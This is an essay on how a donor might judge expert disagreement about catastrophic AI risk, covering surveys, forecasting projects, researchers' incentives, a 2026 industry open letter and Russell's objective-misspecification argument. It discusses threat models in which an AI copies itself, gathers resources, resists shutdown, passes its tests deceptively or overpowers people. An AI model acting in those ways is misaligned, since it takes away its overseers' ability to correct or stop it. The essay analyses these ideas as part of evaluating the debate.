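The organisers had hoped to find cruxes, which are questions due to be answered by 2030 that would change people's minds about 2100. They and the participants thought of about 250. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

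An example from the paper helps to explain why a good crux does so little. A sceptic who puts the catastrophe at 1% thinks some event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it happens she will raise her estimate to 3.37%, and if it doesn't she will lower it to 0.41%:

0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% ≈ 1%

The average of her possible future estimates, weighted by their probability, has to equal her present estimate, because if she expected to end up higher, she should raise her estimate now. So an event that would more than triple her estimate probably won't happen, and if it does, her estimate will still be far below 20%.

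The two sides agreed on some matters. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outdo people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would cause something terrible within the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery, and the worried group saw a 40% chance. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future, the median worried participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450.

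The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The worried participants started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Knowing how to train a neural network would not settle which starting point is better. Even after weeks of studying the arguments, each side said it would learn a lot from seeing its own peers change their minds, so both were still prepared to defer to other people.

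The project is good evidence against the idea that sceptics only need to hear the case for AI risk. But it involved just 22 people, and the organisers chose them because they disagreed. The sceptics had also come through the 2022 tournament without being persuaded, which had already filtered out people who were easy to persuade. An ordinary machine-learning researcher hearing the arguments for the first time might react differently.

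### Whether doubters just haven't read the literature

In 2025 Severin Field, a research fellow in Cambridge, published a survey of AI experts. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 responded. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* describes two clusters of opinion among the respondents. One group saw AI as a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own and that its users can always switch off. The other saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself.

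About 78% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% also agreed that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks of advanced AI. The 78% is not strong evidence that most respondents were worried themselves, because it is easy to agree that researchers should be concerned about something.

Many respondents knew little about AI safety research. A third had never heard of the AI alignment problem or had only heard the name, and 63% said the same of "instrumental convergence", the idea that a system with almost any goal will try to survive and acquire resources along the way. (Only 21% said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, which the paper's abstract misreports as the share who had heard of it.) The people who knew these terms were less likely to hold the tool view. Among respondents familiar with "scalable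 oversight", meaning methods of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others.

Field concludes that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it. The correlations are weak, however. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that the risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers (0.23² ≈ 0.05). Its correlation with the belief that researchers should be concerned was only 0.09.

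It is also unclear whether learning about AI safety makes people worry about AI, since people who are already worried have a good reason to read about the field and so learn its vocabulary. Similarly, people who can explain what a Saturn return is probably take astrology more seriously than people who can't, but that is not a reason for doubters to read more about astrology.

Field's sample illustrates the difficulty. It includes ten AI safety researchers, most of them from the same Cambridge fellowship as him, and as a group they firmly rejected the idea that we can always turn AI off. About 25 of the 111 respondents were familiar with scalable oversight. If those 25 included all ten safety researchers, and none of the ten agreed that we can always turn AI off, the share agreeing among the other 15 would be about 25%, compared with 15% for all 25. A share of 25% is still lower than 41%,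 but a good part of the difference would have come from the safety researchers.

A sceptic could use the same data to argue that ignorance of machine learning explains worry about AI just as well as ignorance of safety research explains doubt. People who knew more about Markov random fields, a fairly advanced topic in machine learning, were more likely to say that human-level AI is too far away to worry about, with a statistically significant correlation of 0.28. The correlation between that belief and knowledge of instrumental convergence, a concept from AI safety research, was −0.14 and not statistically significant.

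Field also ran an experiment to test whether reading about AI risk changes minds. Each respondent read one of four randomly assigned short passages: one by Russell on the alignment problem, a warning about new technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a dramatic account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or an ordinary magazine article that did not discuss the risk. None of them changed opinions by a statistically significant amount. But each took less than five minutes to read, and only 87 people got past that stage, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

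Reading may still have made a difference for some people, perhaps the researchers who, by Karnofsky's account, found much of *Superintelligence* new. But ignorance is a poor general explanation of doubt, since the causation behind the weak correlation might run the other way and the sceptics in the 2023 project barely changed their views after 80 hours.

### Sailors and global warming

Some people who worried about AI thought it pointless to ask AI researchers about the risk. They compared it to asking sailors about global warming because the climate has something to do with oceans. The comparison has some merit. Sailors get years of prompt feedback on their judgement of wind and waves, but this doesn't teach them to predict the temperature in 2100.

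AI researchers build the technology in question, so they are more like engineers who design car engines than like sailors. An engine designer can't say how much the planet will warm, but he knows how much carbon dioxide an engine emits and whether next year's model could emit half as much. Anyone predicting climate change would need figures like these.

The argument for AI risk also depends on technical questions about how a system acquires its objectives and whether people can identify them by looking inside it. A system that earns rewards in training might end up pursuing what its makers intended, the reward itself, or something that merely went along with the reward during training. Machine-learning researchers know more about these questions than philosophers do. Karnofsky's faith in "tool" AI weakened partly because he learned more about these questions.

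If machine-learning researchers' opinions don't count because they haven't studied long-run risk, then people who have studied it but never trained a model also have a gap in their knowledge.

The most eminent researchers disagree with each other about the risk. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared a Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for research that helped start the current boom in AI. Hinton and Bengio now warn of catastrophe, while LeCun dismisses the idea. All three know about as much about machine learning as anyone alive, so their disagreement is unlikely to come from a lack of technical knowledge.

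*But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page on the website for If Anyone Builds It, a book warning that AI could kill everyone, treats this split as a sign of an immature field. It contrasts this with the Manhattan Project, whose scientists would almost all have agreed that nuclear war could be a global catastrophe. This is plausible, but it should lower confidence in every view of the risk, including the book's, because in an immature field nobody has much of Goldman's tested knowledge, whether they are alarmed or calm. The website advises readers to judge the arguments for themselves. That is reasonable, but a layperson can't check some of the premises and still has to ask someone about those.

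### What to ask a machine-learning researcher

Of the four claims a MIRI donor was betting on, machine-learning researchers could best judge the first, that human-level AI is possible within decades. They can see which methods are improving and which have stalled. In forecasts made in 2022, experts underestimated AI progress, but by much less than superforecasters did. So far, though, that advantage has only appeared in forecasts two or three years ahead. The donor should treat researchers' forecasts of human-level AI by 2040 or 2060 as one rough estimate among several.

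On the second claim, that advanced AI could be catastrophic by default, she should ask machine-learning researchers about the technical premises, not the conclusion. A researcher can tell her whether today's training methods reliably give a system the goals its makers wanted, but he has no special knowledge of how governments would react if those methods failed, or of whether a machine smarter than people could overpower them. The two sides in the 2023 project disagreed mostly about such questions.

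The third claim, that work done now would help, falls partly within machine-learning researchers' competence. They spend their careers guessing which projects will produce results, and they soon find out whether they were right. So when most of those surveyed in 2016 ranked work on Russell's problem below other work in AI, a donor should have suspected that there wasn't yet much useful work to do on it. But the researchers had no practice at long-range guesses, such as whether research on the systems of 2016 would carry over to those of 2040.

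Machine-learning researchers were least able to judge the fourth claim, that MIRI in particular deserved the money, because so much of its research was in formal logic. A researcher could still have told the donor whether MIRI's theorems had any connection with the systems he was building, so it would have been well worth calling one before she sent $1,000.

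## Incentives of AI researchers and of those who warned

A machine-learning researcher consulted by a donor in 2015 might have known a great deal and still given a slanted answer, because his salary, his grants and his opinion of himself all depended on AI being a good thing to build. MIRI's staff were also biased, because their funding depended on donors believing that AI was dangerous. Each side could therefore try to debunk the other, which means discounting its opinion by pointing to a bias or ignorance that would explain the opinion whether or not it was true.

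### Why researchers might play down the danger

The simplest incentive is money. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) compares AI developers to the tobacco companies that called cigarettes safe, and lists what they stand to lose: careers, reputations, funding and stock options. He works on AI safety himself, so he is hardly neutral. His one piece of direct evidence is that some senior researchers, worried that a paper on deliberately malevolent AI might harm the development and funding of AI research, contacted its authors. He doesn't say how many. Their worry shows that they thought publicity about danger could harm AI research, though not that they believed the paper.

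Researchers also remembered earlier collapses in support for AI, which they call "winters". In 2013 Yann LeCun wrote that "hype killed AI four times in the last five decades". *AI Researchers On AI Risk* takes the remark from a Slate article, which used it to explain why talk of demons annoyed computer scientists. But LeCun wrote it before Musk or Hawking gave their warnings, so he was presumably complaining about people who promise too much. Fear of another winter gives researchers a reason to say that human-level AI is far away, though they have a reason to say the opposite when they apply for grants.

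Karnofsky also had the impression that researchers avoided MIRI's topics for fear of looking unserious, and a few researchers said something similar. Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision at Imperial College London, wrote that he had taken the idea of superhuman AI very seriously since 2006, "at the risk of going out on a limb" among proper scientists. David McAllester, an AI researcher in Chicago, wrote that most academics in computer science dismissed any talk of real success in AI. Both men said what they thought anyway, but there is no way to count the researchers who stayed silent out of fear.

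### Bengio's account of himself

Yoshua Bengio offers better evidence because he describes pressure he experienced himself. In 2015, Popular Science quoted him among the researchers who disputed the alarm about AI. By 2023 he was warning of catastrophe, and that August he tried to explain why he had taken so long to do so.

Bengio says in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book on the control of AI. He understood the argument intellectually, but still believed that AI research was on a good course. He kept feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way" when it came to catastrophe. He thinks most researchers want to see themselves as fundamentally good, and that it is painful to suspect that your work could be very destructive. He told TIME that the experience was like living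 well all your life and then learning that you had been building a bomb.

He also gives a different reason, which is that he sincerely believed human-level AI was decades to centuries away and that nobody could design safety mechanisms for machines so unlike the ones in his laboratory. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he looked for its failures first, but within a month or two it had impressed him. He later revised his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

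The two reasons are hard to separate. If self-interest alone had held him back, ChatGPT shouldn't have changed his mind, since it made his field more valuable than ever. But he had read and understood Russell's case three years earlier, so he can't have been merely uninformed. He probably believed sincerely in the long timeline but didn't want to examine that belief closely. He also gave this account after changing his mind, and people who change their minds tend to judge their former selves harshly.

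Bengio now has interests on the other side. Sharon Goldman (2026) reports in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* that Coefficient Giving and the Future of Life Institute fund his new nonprofit, LawZero, which designs AI with no goals of its own. Bengio told her he had become more optimistic "by a big margin" because of this research. That may be true, but the head of such a nonprofit would also like to believe it. In the same interview he accused the leading AI companies of "motivated cognition", in which people keep out thoughts that threaten their self-image, and said he had been guilty of it himself.

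### Why others might exaggerate it

MIRI's staff depended on donors who thought the danger was real. If the staff had decided in 2015 that the danger was small, they would have had to find other work, and MIRI said it would do so. Machine-learning researchers had the same kind of conflict of interest, but theirs favored the view that the danger was small, and they had much more money at stake.

Selection probably matters more than salaries. A commenter on Alexander's post, Harald K, remarked that a surprising number of astrophysicists believe in microbes on Mars, presumably because people who hope to find life there take up the subject. He thought the same was true of AI researchers who believed in superintelligence. The effect must be even stronger among safety researchers, so a poll that finds them worried mostly reflects who chooses to enter the field.

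Evidence about status is thinner, though a warning can bring attention. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, saying that the industry was "gambling with our lives". Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) reports 165 million views for his post, and alleges that the first three accounts to amplify it belonged to people whose groups receive money through a fund that directs Jaan Tallinn's giving. Tallinn, the early MIRI donor, has also invested in Anthropic. Townhall is a partisan outlet, and the article treats these ties as signs of a scheme, but they are equally consistent with Tallinn worrying about AI and funding people who share his worry. Even so, a donor who counts Coxon, the groups and Tallinn as independent sources is probably overcounting.

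### Whether anyone is left to trust

Alexander replied to Harald K that he was happy for people to distrust AI researchers' warnings as biased, but that the same people couldn't also dismiss everyone outside AI as ignorant, "because otherwise you've successfully ruled out ever trusting anyone".

Another reader, Steve Johnson, replied that both groups could well be untrustworthy, each for its own reason. He is right as a matter of logic. Hawking's ignorance of machine learning doesn't make a machine-learning researcher impartial, and some subjects may have no reliable source.

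But a person who dismisses insiders as biased and outsiders as ignorant still has an opinion about AI risk, and is usually an outsider too. A third reader pointed out that if trust means giving weight to what someone thinks, then trusting everyone else 0% amounts to trusting yourself 100%. Johnson avoided this problem by giving people's opinions less weight rather than none. He said that he trusted researchers who had produced working systems far more than he trusted MIRI, although he didn't really trust either.

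### Discounting Andrew Ng

Gregory Lewis, who argues for epistemic modesty, asks anyone who dismisses experts as biased, "How are you better?" The critic may share the bias. If she doesn't, the experts may lose one advantage over her but keep others. And even if she is more reliable than they are, some other group may be more reliable still.

The donor might discount Andrew Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars because his employer at the time was the Chinese search company Baidu and his living depended on AI. Hers doesn't, but she has a bias of her own. She belongs to a movement in which worrying about AI is respectable and some of her friends do it professionally, and she would like to think that her $1,000 might help save the world.

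An effective altruist should allow for some wishful thinking on Ng's part because of his salary, but he is still a much better judge of current software than she is. On the dangers of far more capable machines, allowing for that bias may leave his judgment only about as reliable as hers, which is no reason to replace his opinion with her own.

She should next look for researchers without Ng's conflict of interest. Academics are the obvious candidates, although they want grants and good reputations, and many consult for companies. The surveys are the best record of their views, and by 2017 a typical estimate of the chance of disaster was between 5% and 8%. If she disregards Ng's opinion, she should therefore move towards that range. Ng's job at Baidu is not a reason to adopt MIRI's view that catastrophe was highly probable.

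Yampolskiy's paper fails the same tests. He attributes scepticism to causes such as ignorance of the literature, exposure to weak versions of the argument, and conflicts of interest, and finds it hard to see how "a sharp mind" could study the best of the literature and remain unconvinced. Yet the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project hardly changed their views, and most of them were superforecasters, whose reputations didn't rest on AI. Lewis is especially suspicious of debunking arguments so general that they leave the person making them with no peers, and notes that most crackpots can explain why the establishment ignores them.

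### Statements against interest

Incentives can also make testimony more credible. Courts that normally exclude second-hand statements often admit one that damaged the person who made it, on the theory that people rarely invent things that hurt them.

In an invented example, a researcher with a career in AI has a 20% chance of warning the public if the concern is sound and a 5% chance if it isn't. Otherwise he says that all is well. The donor again starts with a 30% probability that the concern is sound. If he warns her, her odds quadruple and the probability rises to 63%. If he reassures her, it falls only to about 27%, because he would probably have reassured her even if the concern were sound.

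Someone who raises money for AI safety might warn of danger with probability 0.95 if the danger is serious and 0.8 if it is small. His warning should raise a listener's estimate that the danger is serious from 30% to about 34%. If he instead announces that he was wrong and the danger is small, her estimate should fall from the same 30% to about 10%.

These figures assume that she picked the speaker before she knew what he would say, but reporters don't choose whom to quote that way. Also, a man who loses something by making a statement probably believes it, but he may still be wrong.

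The best-known example is Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in May 2023 after a decade there and said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. He was casting doubt on the research that had made him famous, and neither Google nor his reputation as an inventor stood to gain from it. But he was 75, with little left to prove, so he had less to lose by leaving than a researcher of 35 would have had. His departure is strong evidence that he meant what he said, but weaker evidence that he was right, because LeCun, who knows about as much, disagrees with him.

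### When AI became a large business

In 2015 a warning about AI could do little to raise any company's share price. Bengio describes the field he joined in 1986 as a pure pursuit of knowledge, and says that industry became dominant only in the last decade. By 2026 there was far more money in AI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, mentions advertisements for entry-level jobs at Anthropic that pay around $400,000, and a market that the company reportedly values at $30 trillion.

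Researchers therefore could lose far more than a grant if the public decides that their product is dangerous. But a company that says its product could threaten humanity is also telling investors that the product is very powerful. Doubters have commercial interests too. Townhall, arguing against regulation, names Meta as the competitor most exposed to a federal approval process, because its models are open.

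Both kinds of pressure apply to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that employees of the leading AI companies published that July. It soon had more than 1,200 signatures. The letter says that capabilities may accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The headline of Gold (2026), *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, overstates the request, since the letter asks for the means to slow down later.

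More than a thousand insiders saying that their own industry may get out of control looks like a huge statement against interest. How much it cost them depends on where they worked. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints a rough count of the signatures, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatures | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
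| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Anthropic endorsed the letter and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, so employees there risked little by signing. OpenAI also endorsed it. Meta declined to comment, so the signature of Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, is stronger evidence of sincere agreement than one from Anthropic. Anthropic's large share could reflect the low risk of signing there, or worried people may choose to work at a company that advertises its caution. The people who didn't sign may have disagreed, been too busy, or worked in non-research jobs such as sales.

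The request also carried little competitive risk. No company would lose its place if they all slowed down together, and the letter's complaint is that none can slow down alone without falling behind. Signatories didn't have to agree about much either. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes Danny Sawyer of Google, who thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but signed because a planned approach is better than a panicked one. The letter rules out the 2015 claim that people who build AI aren't worried, but a donor can't learn from it how worried they are.

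### Warnings from the head of a company

In September 2026, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for the industry to slow down, with outside evaluators inside every leading company, coordination between companies and eventually an agreement with China. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

Critics attributed the AI companies' appeals for regulation to commercial self-interest. In a post reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, told Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman to "go ahead" and slow down, since they led the field and needed nobody's permission. He said that anything more would be a bid for regulatory capture, in which an industry gets control of the rules meant to restrain it. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to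 regulate them' says JD Vance* reports that Vice President Vance called the companies' appeals "a bit of a Trojan horse". Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* responds to his question by citing the economist George Stigler's argument that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit.

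Compulsory audits would plausibly hurt start-ups more than giant companies, because an audit costs both about the same. Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere but thinks that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic. He also doubts that the evaluators would stay independent, because people who work beside Anthropic's staff for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for jobs there.

Sacks's own post weakens the charge, though. He says slowing down is good business anyway, because the companies face huge liability if their products enable a cyberattack, and customers dislike models that misbehave. If so, Amodei had a selfish reason to slow down even without friendly regulation. But the public alarm may also hurt Anthropic. Townhall cites a CNBC report that the company's filing for investors would list a backlash against AI as a risk.

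The donor can also check whether someone's views on AI risk predate their financial interest in AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that he was working on AI's risks by 2016, long before Anthropic existed, and Karnofsky's account from that year supports him. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* points out that Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister Daniela. Karnofsky is therefore an interested party when he discusses AI today. But he had changed his mind about the risk by early 2015, before Anthropic existed, so his interest in the company can't explain that change.

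People can still grow surer of a belief they held early because it has become profitable. The donor would do better to consider separately whether each claim in Amodei's essay serves his interests. His call for regulation might help Anthropic whether or not AI is dangerous, so it should hardly change her view in either direction. But Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that he also wrote that AI systems had behaved in ways their developers hadn't intended, and that less severe incidents of this kind had happened at Anthropic. A company about to sell shares, and open to lawsuits over its products, has strong reasons to leave that out, so she should give this admission more weight.

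## Judging the arguments directly

Whether people benefit from a conclusion doesn't affect how good their argument for it is, so a donor who could assess the case for AI risk herself would not need to know what Ng or Amodei stood to gain. In 2014 the fullest version of the case was Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. One of the shortest was a sentence Stuart Russell wrote for Edge.org that November, in reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. Lanier (2014) had complained in *The Myth Of AI* that people who feared AI were adding "a layer of religious thinking" to what should be a technical field.

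Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, argues that a system optimising a function of n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them, will often push the rest to extreme values. If people care about one of those remaining variables, they may badly dislike the result. He compares this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

An invented example shows where the extremes come from. A program runs a factory beside a river that holds 100 units of water. If it takes x units, the factory's output is 10√x, so each further unit adds less than the one before. The program's objective mentions only output. It will take all 100 units, because even the last one adds something, and the river will run dry. The final ten units raise output only from about 95 to 100. Suppose its makers now add a term for the water left behind, so that the program maximises

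10√x + 8√(100 − x)

It will take about 61 units and leave 39, and output will be 78.

Russell was right to write "often", because a variable that the objective leaves out goes to an extreme only when the program can trade it for something the objective includes. If the factory didn't need water, for example, the program would have no reason to touch the river. More powerful programs can make more of these trades, and a very powerful one could trade almost anything, since most of what people value takes up space, matter or energy that it could use for something else.

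### What the donor had to accept

Russell's sentence is only one step in the case for catastrophe. Danaher (2015), in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, picks out three more from Bostrom's book, and Bostrom also needed an answer to people who would simply test the machine first. Written out in full, the argument has about six premises:

1. People can build a machine that is far better than they are at achieving goals.
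2. Such a machine could have almost any goal, because intelligence doesn't guarantee kindness.
3. The goal its makers give it will probably leave out something people care about.
4. Almost any goal gives the machine a reason to keep running and to gather resources.
5. The machine could become too powerful for anyone to stop or correct.
6. Tests beforehand would not reveal the danger.

A layperson could check several of these arguments in an afternoon. To see how easily a goal leaves something out, she can play a game often used by people worried about AI, in which one player writes an instruction for an all-powerful servant and the other looks for a disastrous way of obeying it. The claim that a machine would seek resources and avoid being switched off takes only a moment's thought, since a machine built to make paperclips makes none while it is off and can make more with more steel.

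Whether intelligence makes a being kinder is a philosophical question, and an engineer is no better placed than a donor to follow the debate. Danaher has some sympathy for the view that it does. He suggests that if there are objective moral truths, a more intelligent being may be more likely to discover them and act on them. But the argument for AI risk requires only that an intelligent machine with a bad goal is possible.

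The donor can't check whether a machine could overpower everyone, or whether it would get through its tests. Lanier thought people were wrong to focus on the AI. He imagined small, cheap drones that kill people, and argued that the harm comes from the drones, whether teenagers, terrorists or an AI sends them out. That is a good argument for controlling drones. But a planner that notices countermeasures and works around them is harder to stop than a random process, and the donor would need to know how good a machine could become at that.

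The list also depends on the assumption that the machine will be a maximiser, which picks a goal and pursues it as far as possible. Karnofsky's "tool" objection in 2012 challenged this assumption, and the donor would have to know how engineers build AI systems to judge the objection. Without that knowledge, she could conclude that a powerful maximiser with a badly chosen goal would be dangerous, but not that anybody would build one.

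When Etzioni criticized Bostrom for relying on surveys, Dafoe and Russell replied in MIT Technology Review that Bostrom's book, *Superintelligence*, had made its impact by clearly explaining why superintelligent AI might do great harm. Bostrom had written that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being close, and he thought the median answers in his own survey gave too little probability to late dates. A reader could therefore reject every poll in the book and still have the whole argument for danger, though she would know less about how soon to act on it. Dafoe and Russell had no data on what had persuaded readers, but Karnofsky's own study of the arguments fits their account.

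### Kaufman's month of reading and interviews

Jeff Kaufman, who in 2015 had believed that the AI-risk advocates were wrong, spent most of July 2017 looking into the question. He posted notes as he went and talked to people with very different opinions, including Michael Littman, one of the four sceptics Naam had quoted, and Dario Amodei, Jacob Steinhardt and Paul Christiano, who all worked on AI safety. In *Superintelligence Risk Project* (2017), Kaufman concluded that he wasn't convinced either way about whether AI risk should be a high priority.

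Kaufman's interviewees ranged from thinking that advanced AI was "overwhelmingly likely to go badly" to thinking it "overwhelmingly likely to go well". Highly qualified researchers also disagreed massively about how capable machine-learning systems already were. If specialists can't agree even about existing systems, a layperson is unlikely to settle the question by reading. Kaufman thought it was possible to understand these questions better, but only with much deeper knowledge of machine learning than he had.

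Kaufman got further on the question of which research to support. According to the best summary he found, by Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy, MIRI's case is that designers who lack a satisfying theory of how an AI should reason will make many mistakes, and that even a minor mistake in a very advanced system is likely to be catastrophic. The machine-learning researchers Kaufman met were mostly negative about MIRI's programme because they doubted that theory could progress without real systems to test it on. Littman worried that the AI-risk community's deductions agreed with each other but that nobody had checked them against the world. He argued that since nobody could tell whether this was progress, it probably wasn't.

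Kaufman was already sceptical that theoretical work could do much for engineering, and he ended up not optimistic about MIRI's approach. He was more favourable to work on existing methods, such as having a system learn its objective from people instead of having someone write it by hand. But he suspected that researchers could do much of this work more efficiently later. He thought most of the current value lay in slowly building up a field, partly because machine-learning researchers disliked MIRI and Musk so much that he feared they would come to treat safety as a subject for other people.

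After a month's work, he was most of the way to an answer about MIRI but still undecided about the danger. He drew on conversations as well as argument, and says he was leaning one way "from talking to researchers" on whether early work would go to waste. He couldn't publish everything he had heard, because one interviewee spent a long time correcting a draft and then decided against any publication.

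### Garfinkel's second look at the classic case

Ben Garfinkel had longer to think about the arguments. He was a researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, so he had little to gain by finding fault with Bostrom's book. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel (2018) told an effective altruist conference in London that the published arguments were not decisive.

He began with the argument that people should work on AI because it will change the world enormously. He accepted the premise but not the conclusion. Steam engines changed the world too, and it is hard to say what an Englishman of 1780 could have done about them that would predictably benefit people today. A donor needs some reason to think that the outcome isn't already settled and that the effects of acting now would last.

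Garfinkel mostly criticized a scenario he kept finding in writing about AI accidents. In it, a single system suddenly becomes far more capable than any other machine or person. Researchers then give it a simple goal, which it pursues on its own in a way they never intended. Garfinkel thought the case for this scenario relied on vague concepts, such as "optimization power" and "general intelligence", and on toy examples like the paperclip factory, and he wasn't sure how much evidence a thought experiment provides. The literature was also thin, consisting mostly of *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky's essays, and much of it came before the rise of deep learning.

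He saw no clear reason to expect one system to leap ahead of all the others. He also pointed out that the paperclip machine is already brilliant when it receives its goal, whereas in machine learning, roughly speaking, researchers supply a goal or some kind of feedback at the start and the system becomes more capable as it trains. Machines had already learned things that nobody could specify precisely, such as how to recognise a face or fly a helicopter, so it wasn't obvious to him why human preferences should be so much harder to learn.

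This last objection weakens the premise that makers will leave something out of the goal, because they may not have to write one. But the danger remains, because a system can learn in great detail what people want without aiming to provide it, as a good con man does. The risk then depends on what training causes a system to aim at, which a dinner-table game can't show.

By 2020 Garfinkel no longer found the central argument of *Superintelligence* very compelling. When a reader objected that others had noticed its problems earlier, he agreed, in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, and said that Robin Hanson and Katja Grace had written good critiques more than a decade before. He believed that views in the movement had shifted over the previous three years towards slower and smoother progress. This puzzled him because most of the reasons for the shift were available when the book came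 out, so people had to be wrong either then or now. Another participant, who like Garfinkel was relying on memory, said that the range of opinion was already wide in mid-2016 and that few people had changed their minds since, but newcomers with other views had joined.

Garfinkel still supported work on the risk throughout. He knew of no cause that offered a sure way to improve the distant future, and AI offered at least a plausible one. In 2018 he thought that probably fewer than a hundred people worldwide were working on it with the very long term in mind. Two years later he added that the movement might have given AI about the right amount of money and talent even if its views had been badly wrong. This argument is reasonable if the danger is merely plausible and nearly everyone is neglecting it, but it is much more modest than Bostrom's. A donor persuaded by the paperclip factory should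 have become less confident, even if she kept giving.

### An experiment on three thousand readers

Kaufman and Garfinkel were unusually diligent, but Scott Alexander tested what happens when ordinary readers simply read an essay. In 2016 he asked about three thousand readers of his blog to take part, and sorted them into groups by the last digit of their birth date, which is close enough to random. Four groups each read a different essay on AI risk, including one by Alexander and one by Tim Urban, the writer GiveWell had recommended. A fifth group read an essay about whether we live in a simulation, as a placebo. Alexander removed the authors' names, and about two thirds of readers had no idea who had written theirs.

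Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* reports that people's concern about AI risk rose by an average of half a point on a scale of 1 to 10. Readers of the AI essays ended up significantly more concerned than readers of the placebo, but no AI essay did significantly better than another. People who knew only a little about the subject moved by 0.8 points, which Alexander did not consider very different from the overall average.

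He also asked about separate steps in the argument, again on a scale of 1 to 10:

| How likely is it that... | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| people invent human-level AI before 2100 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| human-level AI becomes superintelligent within 30 years | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| human-level AI becomes superintelligent within one year | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| a superintelligent AI turns hostile to humanity | 6.4 | 6.8 |
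| a hostile superintelligence defeats humans | 6.8 | 7.1 |

Readers were most doubtful about the sudden leap, the same step that bothered Garfinkel two years later. Alexander found the readers' doubt encouraging because he didn't think the case for concern strictly needed a sudden leap.

A month later Alexander asked everyone back and found that about two thirds of the effect had lasted. But a reader counted 3,627 people in the first round and only 2,347 in the second, so about a third had dropped out, and they may have been the ones who cared least. If all of them had gone back to their original opinions, the lasting change would have been about 0.2 points. Another reader suspected that people who liked Alexander's blog had raised their answers slightly to please him, since they could usually tell that the essay they had just read was meant to worry them.

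The donor would have learned nothing about AI even from a large and permanent effect. A well-written essay can persuade people of something false, and these essays would probably have raised concern by about half a point whether or not the danger was real. Alexander was studying persuasion and never claimed otherwise. To test whether reading helps people find the truth, he would have needed equally good essays for the other side, and ideally a question whose answer was already known.

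If a donor judges the arguments directly and finishes *Superintelligence* convinced, her conviction shows that the book is persuasive. It is evidence about AI only to the extent that a bad argument would have left her unconvinced. She has some reason to trust her judgment on whether a clever being must be kind, because she can think of the objections, but much less on how fast machines will improve, because she wouldn't recognise a mistake.

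### Which arguments reach the reader

Her library also overrepresents one side, because people who think AI may kill everyone have a stronger reason to write a book about it than people who think the idea is silly and would rather get on with their work. Garfinkel complained that hardly any sceptical experts had written out, point by point, where they disagreed. *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel’s “How sure are we about this AI stuff?”*, a reply to his talk by someone who took the risk seriously, calls this perhaps his most important point. Researchers such as Ng and LeCun found the arguments so obviously misguided that they saw no use in doing more than saying so.

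The arguments that do get written then have to spread. Garfinkel noted that AI is fun to talk about and is a pleasingly contrarian answer to the question of what matters most. Dafoe and Russell used an argument that spreads easily. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. It is a very good story, and it shows that an eminent scientist can be wrong about his own field. But many more scientists must have dismissed an idea and been right, and people rarely tell stories about them.

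One reply is that selection doesn't make a valid argument invalid. A factory program that will drain the river will do so however the donor heard about it. This reply works for the steps of an argument that she can check herself. For the other steps, she has to rely on how hard people have looked for mistakes, and in 2014 they hadn't looked very hard. The best criticism came later, from people who took the risk seriously, including Christiano, who argued in 2018 against a sudden leap in AI capabilities, and Garfinkel himself. They had read the arguments in full, which most sceptics hadn't, but they were also a selected group.

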